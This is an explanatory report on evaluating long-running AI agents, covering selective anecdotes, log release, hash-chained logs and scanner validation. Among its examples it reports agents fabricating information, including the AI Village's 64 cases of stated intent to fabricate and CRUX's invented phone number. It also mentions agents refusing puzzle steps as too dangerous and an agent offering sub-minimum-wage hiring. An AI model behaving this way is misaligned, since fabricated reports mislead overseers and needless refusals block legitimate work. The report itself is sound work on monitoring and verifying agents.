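The team then chooses which episodes from each run to describe. Anthropic wrote that "many other such stories" arose in the second phase. Willison relays that baristas at the Stockholm café put the agent's strangest orders, but not its sensible ones, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. A summary leaves out still more episodes. The summary of the CRUX #1 essay mentions "just two errors" and omits the useless sound switch and the badly formatted screenshot.

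Journalists choose which episodes to repeat. When Andon Market's agent Luna fired a worker, Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, admitted to "playing into the hand" of Andon Labs by covering the firing. Journalists also choose when to report. After two weeks, PYMNTS ran a headline that business had "boomed" at the café. That headline would no longer have fitted in November, when Tuutti reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days.

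The effects of these filters multiply. If failures are r₁ times as likely as ordinary events to pass one filter and r₂ times as likely to pass the next, then

odds of failure among published stories = odds of failure among all events × r₁ × r₂.

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are failures. If the team is 10 times as likely to describe a failure as an ordinary action, and journalists are 20 times as likely to repeat a story about a failure, then public stories about failures will outnumber those about ordinary actions by about 200 to 99. Even if every story is true, about two-thirds of the stories that reach the public will be about failures.

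### The most striking of 1,000 sales

Selection can make even a competent agent look bad. Suppose a simulated shopkeeper misses the right price on each sale by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $2. Half of its errors are smaller than $1.35, and undercharges and overcharges roughly cancel out. The size of its worst undercharge depends heavily on how many sales it makes:

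| Sales | Typical error | Worst undercharge, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.35 | $5.02 |
| 1,000 | $1.35 | $6.48 |
| 10,000 | $1.35 | $7.70 |

A report that describes only the worst of 1,000 sales makes the shopkeeper look almost five times as inaccurate as it usually is. Comparing worst cases can also make the more accurate of two agents look less accurate. If a less accurate shopkeeper has a standard deviation of $2.50 and makes only 100 sales, its worst undercharge averages $6.27, so the better shopkeeper's worst undercharge in 1,000 sales will usually be larger.

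Longer experiments give an agent more chances to behave bizarrely. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of claiming to be human in any conversation, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 conversations. A shop with a three-year lease will therefore probably produce stranger stories than a one-month trial, even if its agent is more reliable.

### The survey of ten studies

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. They found that accounts often came only from the people who ran the experiment, with little independent verification. Almost every study lacked at least one of four things:

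- a clearly defined construct
- documentation of human interventions
- public logs
- a joint account of cost and capability

Two of the ten, Project Vend and a livestream in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*, disclosed no cost at all.

An OpenAI project shows why it matters who writes the account. An employee, Derrick Choi, had the company's GPT-5.3 Codex work on a design tool for 25 hours, and the agent produced 35,000 lines of code. Choi's post described the agent's planning and memory but didn't analyse what the finished tool could and couldn't do. Kapoor and colleagues found no independent evaluation or live demonstration of the tool.

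In another case, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, and reported covering 94% of its features for about $1,100. Other programmers then pointed out security problems and noted that the project had relied heavily on existing tests and software. The 94% figure may well be correct, but it is weaker evidence than it seems of how an agent would do on a project without such tests.

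The *Pokémon* livestream left less room for selective reporting because viewers could watch the agent play. They could see that it was stuck in one area for about 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in around 25.

The survey has selection problems of its own. Kapoor and colleagues call it incomplete and describe the ten studies as prominent, but they give no rule for choosing them. Two co-authors were involved in projects on the list. The survey's table doesn't show which of the four elements each study lacks, so a reader can't count, for example, how many released logs. The general finding is plausible, but the survey doesn't provide a rate for the whole field.

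### Checking Andon Market from outside

Andon Market is easier to check than most agent experiments because anyone can walk in and, most easily, look at the stock. Its homepage promised that each piece was "chosen with care and intent" and advertised the shop "As Seen In The New York Times". But a *New York Times* report, which appears in The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), described two boxes of a knockoff Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags. A photo caption called the inventory seemingly random.

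A visitor can't easily check who makes the decisions. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company wrote that it had signed the lease and let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Fortune reported that the company's shops and cafés are meant to have no human decision-makers. When Sherwood News interviewed Luna by phone, the agent agreed that it was the de facto chief executive, but also mentioned a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs that helps with certain things. The interview is weak evidence of autonomy because a language model's description of its own role may just repeat its instructions.

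The firing in August is a better test. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Stan adds that Luna first had to be reminded of its own rules. Human review is a sensible protection for staff, but a person who can stop a dismissal is a decision-maker. The episode shows that Luna can recommend firing someone, which is much less than the headlines suggest.

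Several outlets covered the firing within a few days, but Pandey attributes the account to Andon Labs, and if the others also relied on the company, their reports don't independently confirm it. Retelling can also add errors, such as the claim that Luna signed the lease, which had appeared by September in the description of Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager*.

Readers need the shop's accounts to check claims about its finances. Thirteen days in, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, responded to the objection that the shop only proved that people were interested in AI. It conceded that some customers came out of curiosity but said that revenue was growing, though this is true of many shops in their second week. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected a profit within three months and that the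 founders thought this unlikely. The founders' doubts seem justified, since Schäfer reported that the shop was still losing money in September. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* also describes the shop and the Stockholm café as struggling to make a profit.

Luna's decisions were not the only cause of the losses, however. The store lead told Axios in April, "We're not pushing sales." The staff may have treated the shop as an experiment rather than a business, and a team more focused on sales might have sold more under the same agent.

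Andon Labs doesn't hide its agents' failures. It published the story of the eggs, and its founders were more pessimistic than Luna. But a start-up that tests agents can benefit from publicity whether its agents do well or badly, so it has an incentive to tell striking stories rather than flattering ones. Readers should be about as cautious with its funniest failures as with its successes.

### What anecdotes are good for

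A single well-documented episode can show that a behaviour is possible, however the author chose it. Anecdotes also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. When an employee told Claudius that people were taking items from its fridge without paying, Claudius wanted to message the unknown thieves and demand payment. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A researcher who reads this can add unauthorised hiring to the next set of tests.

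Anecdotes also suggest hypotheses. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic connected this to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", which it had already described in its safety report on the Claude 4 models. That earlier observation came from a different setting, which makes it more likely that the conversations reflect something about the models and not just this shop. Researchers could test this by pairing agents built on different models and counting how often their conversations drift the same way.

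Anecdotes can be useful evidence, but a single episode doesn't show how often something happens, and it can't confirm an explanation that it suggested.

### When a case study is good evidence

A case study needs to tell readers what rule was used to select its cases, and preferably the team wrote that rule before reading the log. Examples include "every sale that lost more than $50" and "the first complaint of each week". The right rule depends on the purpose, since extreme cases are best for finding weaknesses and random ones for showing ordinary behaviour.

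Even a small random sample of episodes helps readers tell common problems from rare ones, at least roughly. If a team publishes ten randomly chosen episodes alongside its most striking ones, a problem that affects one episode in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once among those ten random episodes, while a problem that affects one in 1,000 has only a 1% chance.

The author should also search for contrary cases, which are episodes that don't fit the proposed explanation. If training to be helpful explains Project Vend's losses, as Anthropic suspects, the agents should lose money mainly when somebody asks for a favour. The shop's own-brand hats, described in Anthropic's report, may be a contrary case. The shop sold them very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't entirely sure why. If no customer had asked for a low price, helpfulness would be a poor explanation for the hats, though it could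 still explain most of the other losses.

A case is especially informative if it supports a claim under conditions where the claim was unlikely to hold. If an agent with good tools and honest customers still gives its stock away, it will probably also do so under harder conditions. The newsroom test is much less informative in this respect, because almost any shopkeeper would lose some stock to a room full of people trying to trick it.

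Finally, the account should include enough of the log to rule out other explanations. It should also continue past the dramatic moment, so that readers can tell whether the agent corrected a mistake an hour later or repeated it for a month.

### CRUX's recommendations and a reporting checklist

Kapoor and colleagues end their paper with six recommendations, which they call preliminary:

1. State which capability the study measures and what would follow from a success.
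2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent automatically during the run, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report cost alongside capability.

Automatic monitoring might have caught the invented phone number in CRUX #1 before it reached Apple. Publishing logs lets outsiders look for episodes that the team left out. But none of the six recommendations covers how a team chooses the episodes it describes, so a study could follow them all and still fill its report with the funniest ones. The checklist below keeps the six and adds items on selection and independence.

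| Item | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability under test, and the claim that a success would support | CRUX |
| Dry runs | How many, how far they went, and what the team changed afterwards | CRUX |
| All runs | Every run the team started, including abandoned ones, and why each ended | Added |
| Interventions | The time, reason and exact action for each | CRUX |
| Monitoring | Who or what watched the agent, how often, and what it flagged | CRUX |
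| Logs | Where to find them, and what the team removed | CRUX |
| Cost | Model usage, staff time and set-up, next to the result | CRUX |
| Choice of episodes | The selection rule, and the number of events it covered | Added |
| Ordinary episodes | Ten chosen at random | Added |
| Contrary cases | Where the team looked, and what it found | Added |
| Aftermath | What the agent and staff did after each episode | Added |
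| Independence | Who ran, paid for and wrote up the study, and which facts an outsider checked | Added |

Most of this takes little time if the team keeps records from the start. The list of all runs is the hardest item to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether the team left any out.

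## Recording and releasing agent logs

Outsiders can use a released log to check a team's account of a run only if the log contains enough to reconstruct what information the agent had and what it did.

### What a log must contain

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They were writing about benchmarks, so the last two rows of the table add what an open-ended field experiment also needs.

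| Part | What to record | What an outsider can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The goal, full prompts, notes from memory, tool descriptions, and exact model and scaffold versions | What the agent knew, and which agent it was |
| Execution | Every model output, tool result and error message, with times and costs | What the agent did, and in response to what |
| Outputs | The results and, for each grade, the material graded, the rubric and the decision | Whether the agent succeeded, and by what rule |
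| Surroundings | Copies of web pages, invoices and bank statements, and a record of interventions | Whether the agent's information was true, and who helped it |
| Gaps | When and why recording stopped | Whether nothing happened or the record is missing |

A model's inputs can be hard to reconstruct, even for a benchmark, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply some of them. Logs should also include grading, because graders make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one set of tasks that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

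An hour without log entries could mean that the agent was idle or that recording stopped. If the scaffold writes a short entry every minute or so, even when the agent is idle, a gap in the log shows that recording stopped.

A short log entry can lead readers to a different conclusion about an agent than a fuller entry would. Suppose a shop's log contains only this entry: "Day 12, 10:14. Agent set the price of the lamp to $4." The lamp normally sells for $40, so from this entry alone the agent seems to be bad at pricing.

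| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, session and step | Shop 1, session 212, step 31 |
| Model and scaffold | Dated model version; scaffold 3.2 |
| Relevant instruction | "Charge twice what the item cost." |
| Tool result | Stock list: lamp, cost $2.00 |
| Model output | "The lamp cost $2, so I'll charge $4." |
| Action and result | Set price to $4.00; accepted |
| Outside record | Supplier's invoice: lamp, $20.00 |
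| Model cost | $0.02 |
| Last human intervention | Day 11, 16:40: an assistant typed in the stock list |
| Grade | Pricing error, under the rule "more than half below the usual price" |
| Gaps | No screenshots from 10:12 to 10:15 |

The agent followed its instructions, and the assistant had probably misplaced the decimal point. A more careful agent might still have noticed that $2 is very little for a lamp. Without the tool result and the invoice, nobody could tell a typing error from bad judgment.

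### The price of missing metadata

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 public logs from 21 benchmarks to find out how models differ in their working habits. They had to discard about 6% of the logs: 18,294 contained only a result, and they couldn't identify the task in another 1,969 or the scaffold in another 200.

The scaffold matters because its instructions to plan may be the only reason an agent plans a lot. Zhao and colleagues estimated each scaffold's effect and subtracted it, which is impossible when the scaffold is unknown. In this step, they also excluded scaffolds that had run only one model, since the scaffold's effect can't be separated from the model's.

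The small loss of 200 logs understates the problem because the study chose benchmarks that publish complete logs. It had also removed 63,485 logs from models outside its scope before it checked for scaffolds.

Logs of long runs were much less complete. In a benchmark of long tasks, 698 logs contained only the last phase of the run, and 503 were complete. Zhao and colleagues excluded the 698 before counting their collection, so their study lost 58% of that benchmark's runs. A field experiment could lose data the same way if its scaffold overwrites the log whenever a new session begins.

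### Log formats

Three formats cover much of what a team needs, though each has a weakness for runs that last months.

| Format | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | Weakness for long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | Task, model, messages, timed events and scores | In use, with a compact default format | Designed around separate test items |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Names for model calls, agent steps, token counts and evaluation results | Still in development | Field names can change partway through |
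| Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) | Messages, reasoning, tool calls, results, tokens and cost | Version 1.8 | Some software writes the file only when the run ends |

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes how researchers can turn Inspect logs into tables with one row per evaluation, test item, message or event. This works well for a benchmark with 500 items, but an experiment in which an agent runs a shop for three months would be a single very large item. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, plain-text logs can be slow to open above 50 MB. Inspect also has a command for recovering the logs of crashed runs, which matters more for longer runs.

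OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines common names for the data that different programs record. These names are still changing, and Greptime (2026) lists the changes by version. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". If a team updated its software across this change in the middle of a run, a search for either name would miss part of the log. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, and that this repository still had no official release on 21 August.

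ATIF comes from Harbor, a framework for testing agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* still lists version 1.4 as current, but Zhao and colleagues converted their whole collection to version 1.8, and the independent software package *atif* implements that version, including embedded subagent logs. An ATIF file can also refer to a file that continues it, as code by The Go Authors (2026) shows, so a team could write one file per day and link them. Daily files would be wise because the exporter in NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* writes its file only when the top-level agent finishes. If the computer failed on day 89 of a 90-day run, there might be no file.

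Harbor's checking tool confirms that step numbers run in order, timestamps have the right form and tool results match tool calls, but a log of invented events could still pass these checks.

Converting a log can also lose information. Zhao and colleagues replaced images with placeholders, which would remove most of what an agent in the AI Village sees of its screen. An agent's own session files are lossless but specific to that agent's software, so a team should keep both the original files and a converted copy. Letta (2026) offers a format that keeps only minimal details so that other agents can read past sessions using little compute. This format is useful for an agent's memory but not for checking claims.

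None of these formats captures a bank balance or a shelf of unsold stock unless the team's own software adds it.

### Storing a run that lasts months

Zheng and Yang (2026) argue in *TrajectoryDB* that agent logs need a new kind of database, and outline a proposal for one. Records of one run often end up in several files and systems, without identifiers that link each request to a session. Requests in the same run can be hours or days apart, so software that groups records by time may split one run into many.

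Scaffolds also replace old messages with summaries to save space. If an agent then breaks a rule, researchers need the original messages to check whether a summary omitted the rule. If a model later labels a step as a failure, the database should record the model, the criterion and the messages it used, so that researchers can redo the judgment when any of these change.

Repetition is a further problem, because each request to a model usually includes the earlier conversation. If every step adds k tokens and every request contains everything so far, a log that stores n full requests contains

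k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If a log saves the agent's full context at every step, a run of 1,000 steps that each add 500 tokens takes up about 250 million tokens, of which 500,000 are new text. Meridian Labs' *Database Schema* warns of this quadratic growth. Clearing the context every 40 steps, roughly as the AI Village does, would reduce the total to about 10 million tokens, not counting the notes that carry over. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards removes most of the remaining repetition, and Inspect has done this since version 0.3.206.

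A team running one shop can avoid much of the trouble by labeling every event with run, session, step and parent-agent numbers when it happens, and by keeping all the text that summaries replace. The team probably doesn't need a new database to do this.

### The AI Village archive

The largest release among the recurring cases is AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which covers more than a year and is available on Hugging Face. It contains about 1.14 million computer actions from 37,000 sessions, along with 165,000 memory notes, 123,000 chat messages and a timeline of 233,000 events, some of which repeat chat messages. The screenshots are separate image files. AI Digest updates the dataset roughly weekly.

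AI Digest reviews requests for access by hand. Applicants describe their intended use and agree to cite the project and report publications. They also agree not to try to identify people, and not to train AI systems on the data without written permission.

The archive's main omission is the raw record of model calls, which contains the exact prompts. AI Digest may share this record separately with vetted researchers. Everyone else can use an agent's notes and recent events to estimate what it saw, but can't confirm it. The archive is therefore better evidence of what agents did than of why they did it.

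The scaffold's code isn't public either, but a dated changelog lists edits to prompts, new and removed tools, model upgrades, and changes to memory and to the set of agents. AI Digest asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. The listed categories don't include running hours, although the Village's newsletter confirms that these have increased. An unchanged agent would send more messages per day if it ran for longer each day, so researchers should use the timestamps to calculate hourly rates.

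The timestamps are also safer to use than the Village's day numbers. AI Digest says the day numbers start on 2 April 2025 and skip most weekends, but Gemini 3 Pro's message about "Day 274, December 31st, 2025" fits a count of every calendar day. A count without weekends would have reached only about 200 by then. Using AI Digest's description to convert day numbers into dates could therefore produce errors of months.

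Even a complete archive contains false statements. AI Digest warns that agents sometimes misreport what happened and advises checking the screenshots. It also warns that the archive's automatic daily summaries contain errors, because the model that wrote them had no access to the contents of the computer sessions.

### The CRUX logs

For CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues recorded all the agent's actions, reasoning traces and screenshots, and released the full logs through the project's website. An outsider can use them to check that the agent invented the phone number, or that nobody had told it to reduce its running costs. The logs can't show how Apple's reviewers reached their decision.

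The logs could also show how the scaffold was configured. Kapoor and colleagues kept OpenClaw close to its defaults, but they mention in a footnote to their essay that they added a subagent to verify the agent's outputs. The subagent might have caught some mistakes, so readers need the configuration to judge how an ordinary OpenClaw user would fare.

Logs of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so outside readers may well find things in released logs that the team missed. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that releasing logs makes the run repeatable.

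In CRUX's second experiment, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, code repositories and logs for one of the two research papers. They held back the detailed logs for the other because the human researchers' own paper was not yet public.

### Obstacles to release

The hardest obstacle is the personal data of people who never agreed to take part, such as strangers who received an agent's email. A team can replace each name with a stable label, such as "Person 17", so that readers can still follow a conversation. But a quoted sentence or an unusual job may still identify someone, so sensitive exchanges need restricted access or removal. Redaction can also remove harmless material that researchers could use. The AI Village's archive hides some screenshots flagged as containing personal information, and AI Digest says many of these were false alarms.

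Agents use real accounts, so their logs contain passwords and access keys. AI Digest automatically replaces these with the word "REDACTED" but does not guarantee that it found them all. Changing every password and revoking every key before the release is safer, because any left in the logs will no longer work. Numbered labels such as "Key 1" and "Key 2" would preserve more information than a single word. In CRUX #1, for example, readers could tell whether the key that the agent eventually found was one it had received earlier.

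Commercial secrets often lose their value with time, so delaying release may be enough to protect them. A shop could publish its supplier prices a year later, or publish price ranges immediately.

Model providers often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the research team can't release the full text. The missing text matters because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before they affect its actions. The log should label reasoning as full, summarised or hidden, and give the full reasoning's length in tokens, a field OpenTelemetry's conventions have included since version 1.41. If a 60-word summary of 4,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that the model never suspected one.

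### Detecting edited logs

A team could also change its log after the run, to hide an embarrassing episode or just to tidy it up. A hash makes such changes detectable. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. For log entries e₁, e₂ and so on, the scaffold can calculate

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts. Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, so editing day 12 changes every later one. If the team publishes the latest fingerprint each evening, it can't quietly rewrite earlier days.

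Redaction would normally break this chain. To prevent that, the scaffold can hash each field together with a long random number and build the chain from those hashes. The team can then remove a phone number from the public log but leave its hash in place. An auditor who receives the phone number and the random number can confirm that they match the hash. If the hash didn't include the random number, anyone could recover the phone number by hashing every possible one.

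A valid chain doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when the scaffold wrote them. Checking that requires outside records, such as bank statements.

The AI Village archive is updated over time, so two researchers who download it a month apart will get different data. Each should state which version they used. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logs from GitHub's coding agent, makes this easy by numbering its releases so that researchers can request a specific version.

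### Public, restricted and audited access

When a log is public, as it is for CRUX #1, anyone can download it, including critics the team would not choose to share it with. Public access is the best arrangement for finding mistakes, but it also exposes anything the redaction missed.

When access to logs is restricted, as it is for the AI Village, the owner approves each reader and sets conditions. This protects people better, but the owner could turn away a critic. That would be easier to notice if the owner published the approval criteria and the number of refusals.

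Under audited access, an independent auditor inspects the complete log on the team's own systems and publishes a judgment. Because the data stay there, this suits logs full of customers' messages or supplier contracts. Readers have to trust the auditor, who may miss things a larger group would find.

A team can combine these approaches. With a shop, for example, it could publish a redacted log, let approved researchers read the customers' messages, and have an auditor confirm that the public log matches the original and that the redactions hide only what the team says they hide. If the team can afford only one audit, the auditor should concentrate on the passages that support the study's main claims.

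## Analysing very long logs

An auditor with a complete log still has to find the passages that matter. One long run can produce 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Researchers therefore use scanners, automated procedures that label log passages. Some scanners search for fixed words, and others ask a language model (the judge) to classify each passage. Both kinds make mistakes, which researchers have to measure before relying on a scanner's count.

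### Seven steps from log to result

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) divides log analysis into seven steps. Its running example is a set of cybersecurity puzzles on which agents scored unexpectedly low.

| Step | What researchers do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | State the general question | Did the test work as intended? |
| 2. Database | Put the logs in one searchable format and remove incomplete runs | 1,247 logs from four models |
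| 3. Exploration | Read some logs by hand, then search the rest | Some agents called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway |
| 4. Refined question | Name signals that a scanner can detect | Did agents fail because they refused? |
| 5. Scanner | Write the categories and try them on a few logs | Four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
| 6. Validation | Compare the scanner's labels with human labels | A researcher labelled the validation set |
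| 7. Use | Analyse the labels or act on them | Compare refusals across models |

It made sense to read the logs by hand before using the scanner. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few refusals, because the models refused in many ways. A judge can recognise more, but in early trials it sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the log. Dubois and colleagues recommend telling the judge explicitly that its job is to grade, and having it cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the log.

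The finished scanner matched the human labels 99.0% of the time across the four categories. The team then widened one definition because of what it saw in the validation set, and compared the new version with the same set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing on logs that were not used to refine the rubric, which is the judge's written decision procedure. The guide also names two different models as the judge, although Dubois and colleagues themselves advise that a change of model requires a new validation.

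Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles that cover much of the same ground:

1. Decide what the analysis should establish.
2. Check that the logs contain everything the judge needs, such as the agent's full instructions.
3. Validate the labels against human ones.
4. Measure how the labels relate to outcomes.

The evidence researchers need depends on the claim they are making. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database. The invented phone number in CRUX #1 is a finding of this kind. For such findings, the scanner should miss as few incidents as possible, since people can quickly dismiss false alarms. Claims about how often something happens are harder to support because researchers need to know how often the scanner raises false alarms and misses real cases.

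For the fourth principle, researchers first compare how common the behaviour is in successful and failed runs. Suppose agents succeed in 30 of 50 runs in which they check their stock daily, and in 20 of 50 runs in which they don't. The risk ratio is 60% / 40%, or 1.5. This ratio doesn't show that checking stock helps, because agents may check more often when the shop is already going well.

### Coding schemes and Cohen's kappa

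A coding scheme is a written set of categories and rules for labelling events in logs. The unit of coding is the stretch of log that receives one label, such as a message, a conversation or a day. The rules need to cover borderline cases, such as whether a wrong delivery date counts as a false statement to a customer if the supplier gave the agent that date.

To find out whether the rules are clear, two people can label the same passages independently. Suppose they label 200 messages from a shop:

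| | Coder B: false | Coder B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: false | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A: true | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

They agree on 188 messages, or 94%. But most messages are true, so two people who assigned labels at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder kept their own share of "false" labels but assigned them at random. Coder A calls 10% of messages false and Coder B 8%, so pₑ = 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The lower figure makes sense, because of the 24 messages that at least one coder called false, they agreed on only 12.

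Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two coders and with missing labels, is 0.63 here too, but Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently, is 0.93. Researchers should publish the table itself so that readers don't have to rely on one coefficient.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Suppose an agent tells 50 customers that their lamps will arrive in two days, although the supplier's email says two weeks. Two coders who read only the messages to customers will label all 50 messages true and agree perfectly. Language-model judges can also share mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model. A broken scanner that labels every message true would give the same labels on every run and miss every false message.

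### Precision and recall

Three numbers describe a scanner's errors. Precision is the share of flagged passages that show the behaviour. Recall is the share of passages with the behaviour that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of passages without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged.

Researchers often validate a scanner on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged passages, which can make its recall look far too high. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 messages. Reviewers check 100 flagged messages and find 80 real cases, then check 100 unflagged ones and find two. Within this sample, the scanner caught 80 of 82 real cases, or 98%. If these rates hold for all 200 flagged and 9,800 unflagged messages, the scanner caught about 160 real cases and missed about 196, so its recall is about 45%.

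Even that estimate is rough. With two real cases in a sample of 100 unflagged messages, the 95% interval for the share of unflagged messages that are real cases runs from 0.24% to 7%, which puts recall between about 19% and 87%. If recall is the main uncertainty, most of the human labelling should go to unflagged messages.

### The AI Village's 64 fabrications

Rare behaviour makes these problems worse. Tekofsky wrote in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the AI Village's staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing any model state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. Tekofsky reports that the staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it never took. Although the staff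 had followed the agents closely for months, their failure to notice a rare behaviour was weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Tekofsky doesn't explain how the staff flagged the 64 cases or whether people confirmed each one. The cases make up 0.06% of the summaries, and a scanner with 99.9% specificity would raise about 109 false alarms on that many summaries. If the 64 are everything a scanner flagged, a false-alarm rate of 0.06% could account for all of them. But if somebody read and confirmed each case, most are probably real.

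Confirming the flagged cases doesn't show how many the review missed. If the review's recall was 50%, it missed as many true cases as it found, and the total was about 128.

Researchers can correct a measured rate for both kinds of error. If p is the true rate, R the recall and S the specificity, the share of passages that the scanner flags is

q = Rp + (1 − S)(1 − p).

The first term is the real cases it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

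p = (q + S − 1) / (R + S − 1).

If a scanner with 50% recall and 99.9% specificity had flagged 173 of the 109,000 summaries, the formula would give a true rate of about 0.118%, or 128 cases.

The correction works well for common behaviour but can fail badly for rare behaviour. With the same 173 flags, the corrected estimate would be 237 cases if specificity were 99.95% but only 19 if it were 99.85%. Researchers can't easily measure specificity that precisely. If they checked 1,000 innocent summaries and the scanner wrongly flagged one, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 99.4% to almost 100%. Checking all 173 flags by hand is safer because it leaves only recall uncertain.

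Recall is also difficult to measure, because missed cases are hard to find. If 64 cases remained among the unflagged summaries, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them more than half the time. Finding none would also be compatible with as many as 325 missed cases. There are cheaper ways to learn about recall:

- **A broad first scanner** can flag every summary that mentions making something up, leaving a much smaller set for people to read.
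- **Planted cases** can show how many known fabrications the scanner finds, although invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones.
- **Two different scanners** can check each other. If people confirm 40 cases from one and 36 from the other, with 24 in both, the first scanner caught 24 of the second's 36, or two-thirds. The estimated total is then 40 × 36 / 24 = 60, of which the two found 52. If both scanners miss the same subtle cases, the true total is higher.

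The AI Village's rate is also hard to interpret because many of the summaries in its denominator presumably concern clicks and page loads, where an agent has little to fabricate. To estimate how often agents fabricate their reports, the staff would need to count the reports and check a random sample of them.

### What Transect revealed about a research agent

The UK AI Security Institute built the software in *Transect* (October 2026) to help reviewers see how a long run unfolded. It works in five stages:

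1. **Ingest:** it converts the log into a numbered sequence of model outputs.
2. **Select:** the reviewer chooses a task and which attempts at it to analyse.
3. **Scan:** scanners extract facts and label activities.
4. **Store:** the results go into tables.
5. **Render:** the software draws a timeline on which each label links back to its source in the log.

If the reviewer doesn't choose an attempt, the software takes the earliest successful one. Someone studying failures has to change that setting.

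Structural scanners copy recorded facts, such as token counts and operator messages, without using a language model. Judged scanners use a model, the judge, to choose labels from a fixed vocabulary. The team writes this vocabulary before analysing the runs and reuses it for every run of the same kind of task. The built-in vocabularies include "none of the above", because forcing a choice between unsuitable categories can produce labels that are consistent but wrong. The team can use one judge once, the same judge several times, or several different judges.

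The case study covers one run from CRUX's second experiment. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper on detecting when changes in incoming data make a model less accurate. The main agent launched 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from its human operator. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by sub-agents.

The timeline begins with a long period of setting up tools and permissions, during which the operator sent many of their messages. The agent then alternated between building tests and running them, and finally between writing the paper and reviewing it. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as hypothesising and 56 as reflecting. Self-review and writing took 10.7 million of the 14.5 million "new-work" tokens, while developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000. These tokens include new text the agents read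 as well as text they wrote.

This suggests that the agent spent very little effort on new ideas, but there are other explanations. Each output got only one main label, so a brief hypothesis inside a long debugging message would not have counted. The judge also labelled only the main agent's outputs, and in both cases labelled as hypothesising, the main agent passed the work to a sub-agent. Some of the thinking may therefore have taken place in sub-agent outputs, which this scanner didn't cover.

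The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent. It labelled every output five times and gave the same research label each time for 82% of them. The labels were therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that an expert would agree with them. Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour work by their own or similar models. This bias may matter less here because the labels describe activities rather than rate their quality.

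A new phase of work began within three steps after 18 of the 57 operator messages, which is less often than chance would predict. The paper-specific timeline has 129 phases across 580 outputs, so if phase changes were spread at random, one would follow within three steps about half the time. The count therefore doesn't suggest that the messages changed the agent's direction. The rate may be low because so many of the messages arrived during the long set-up period.

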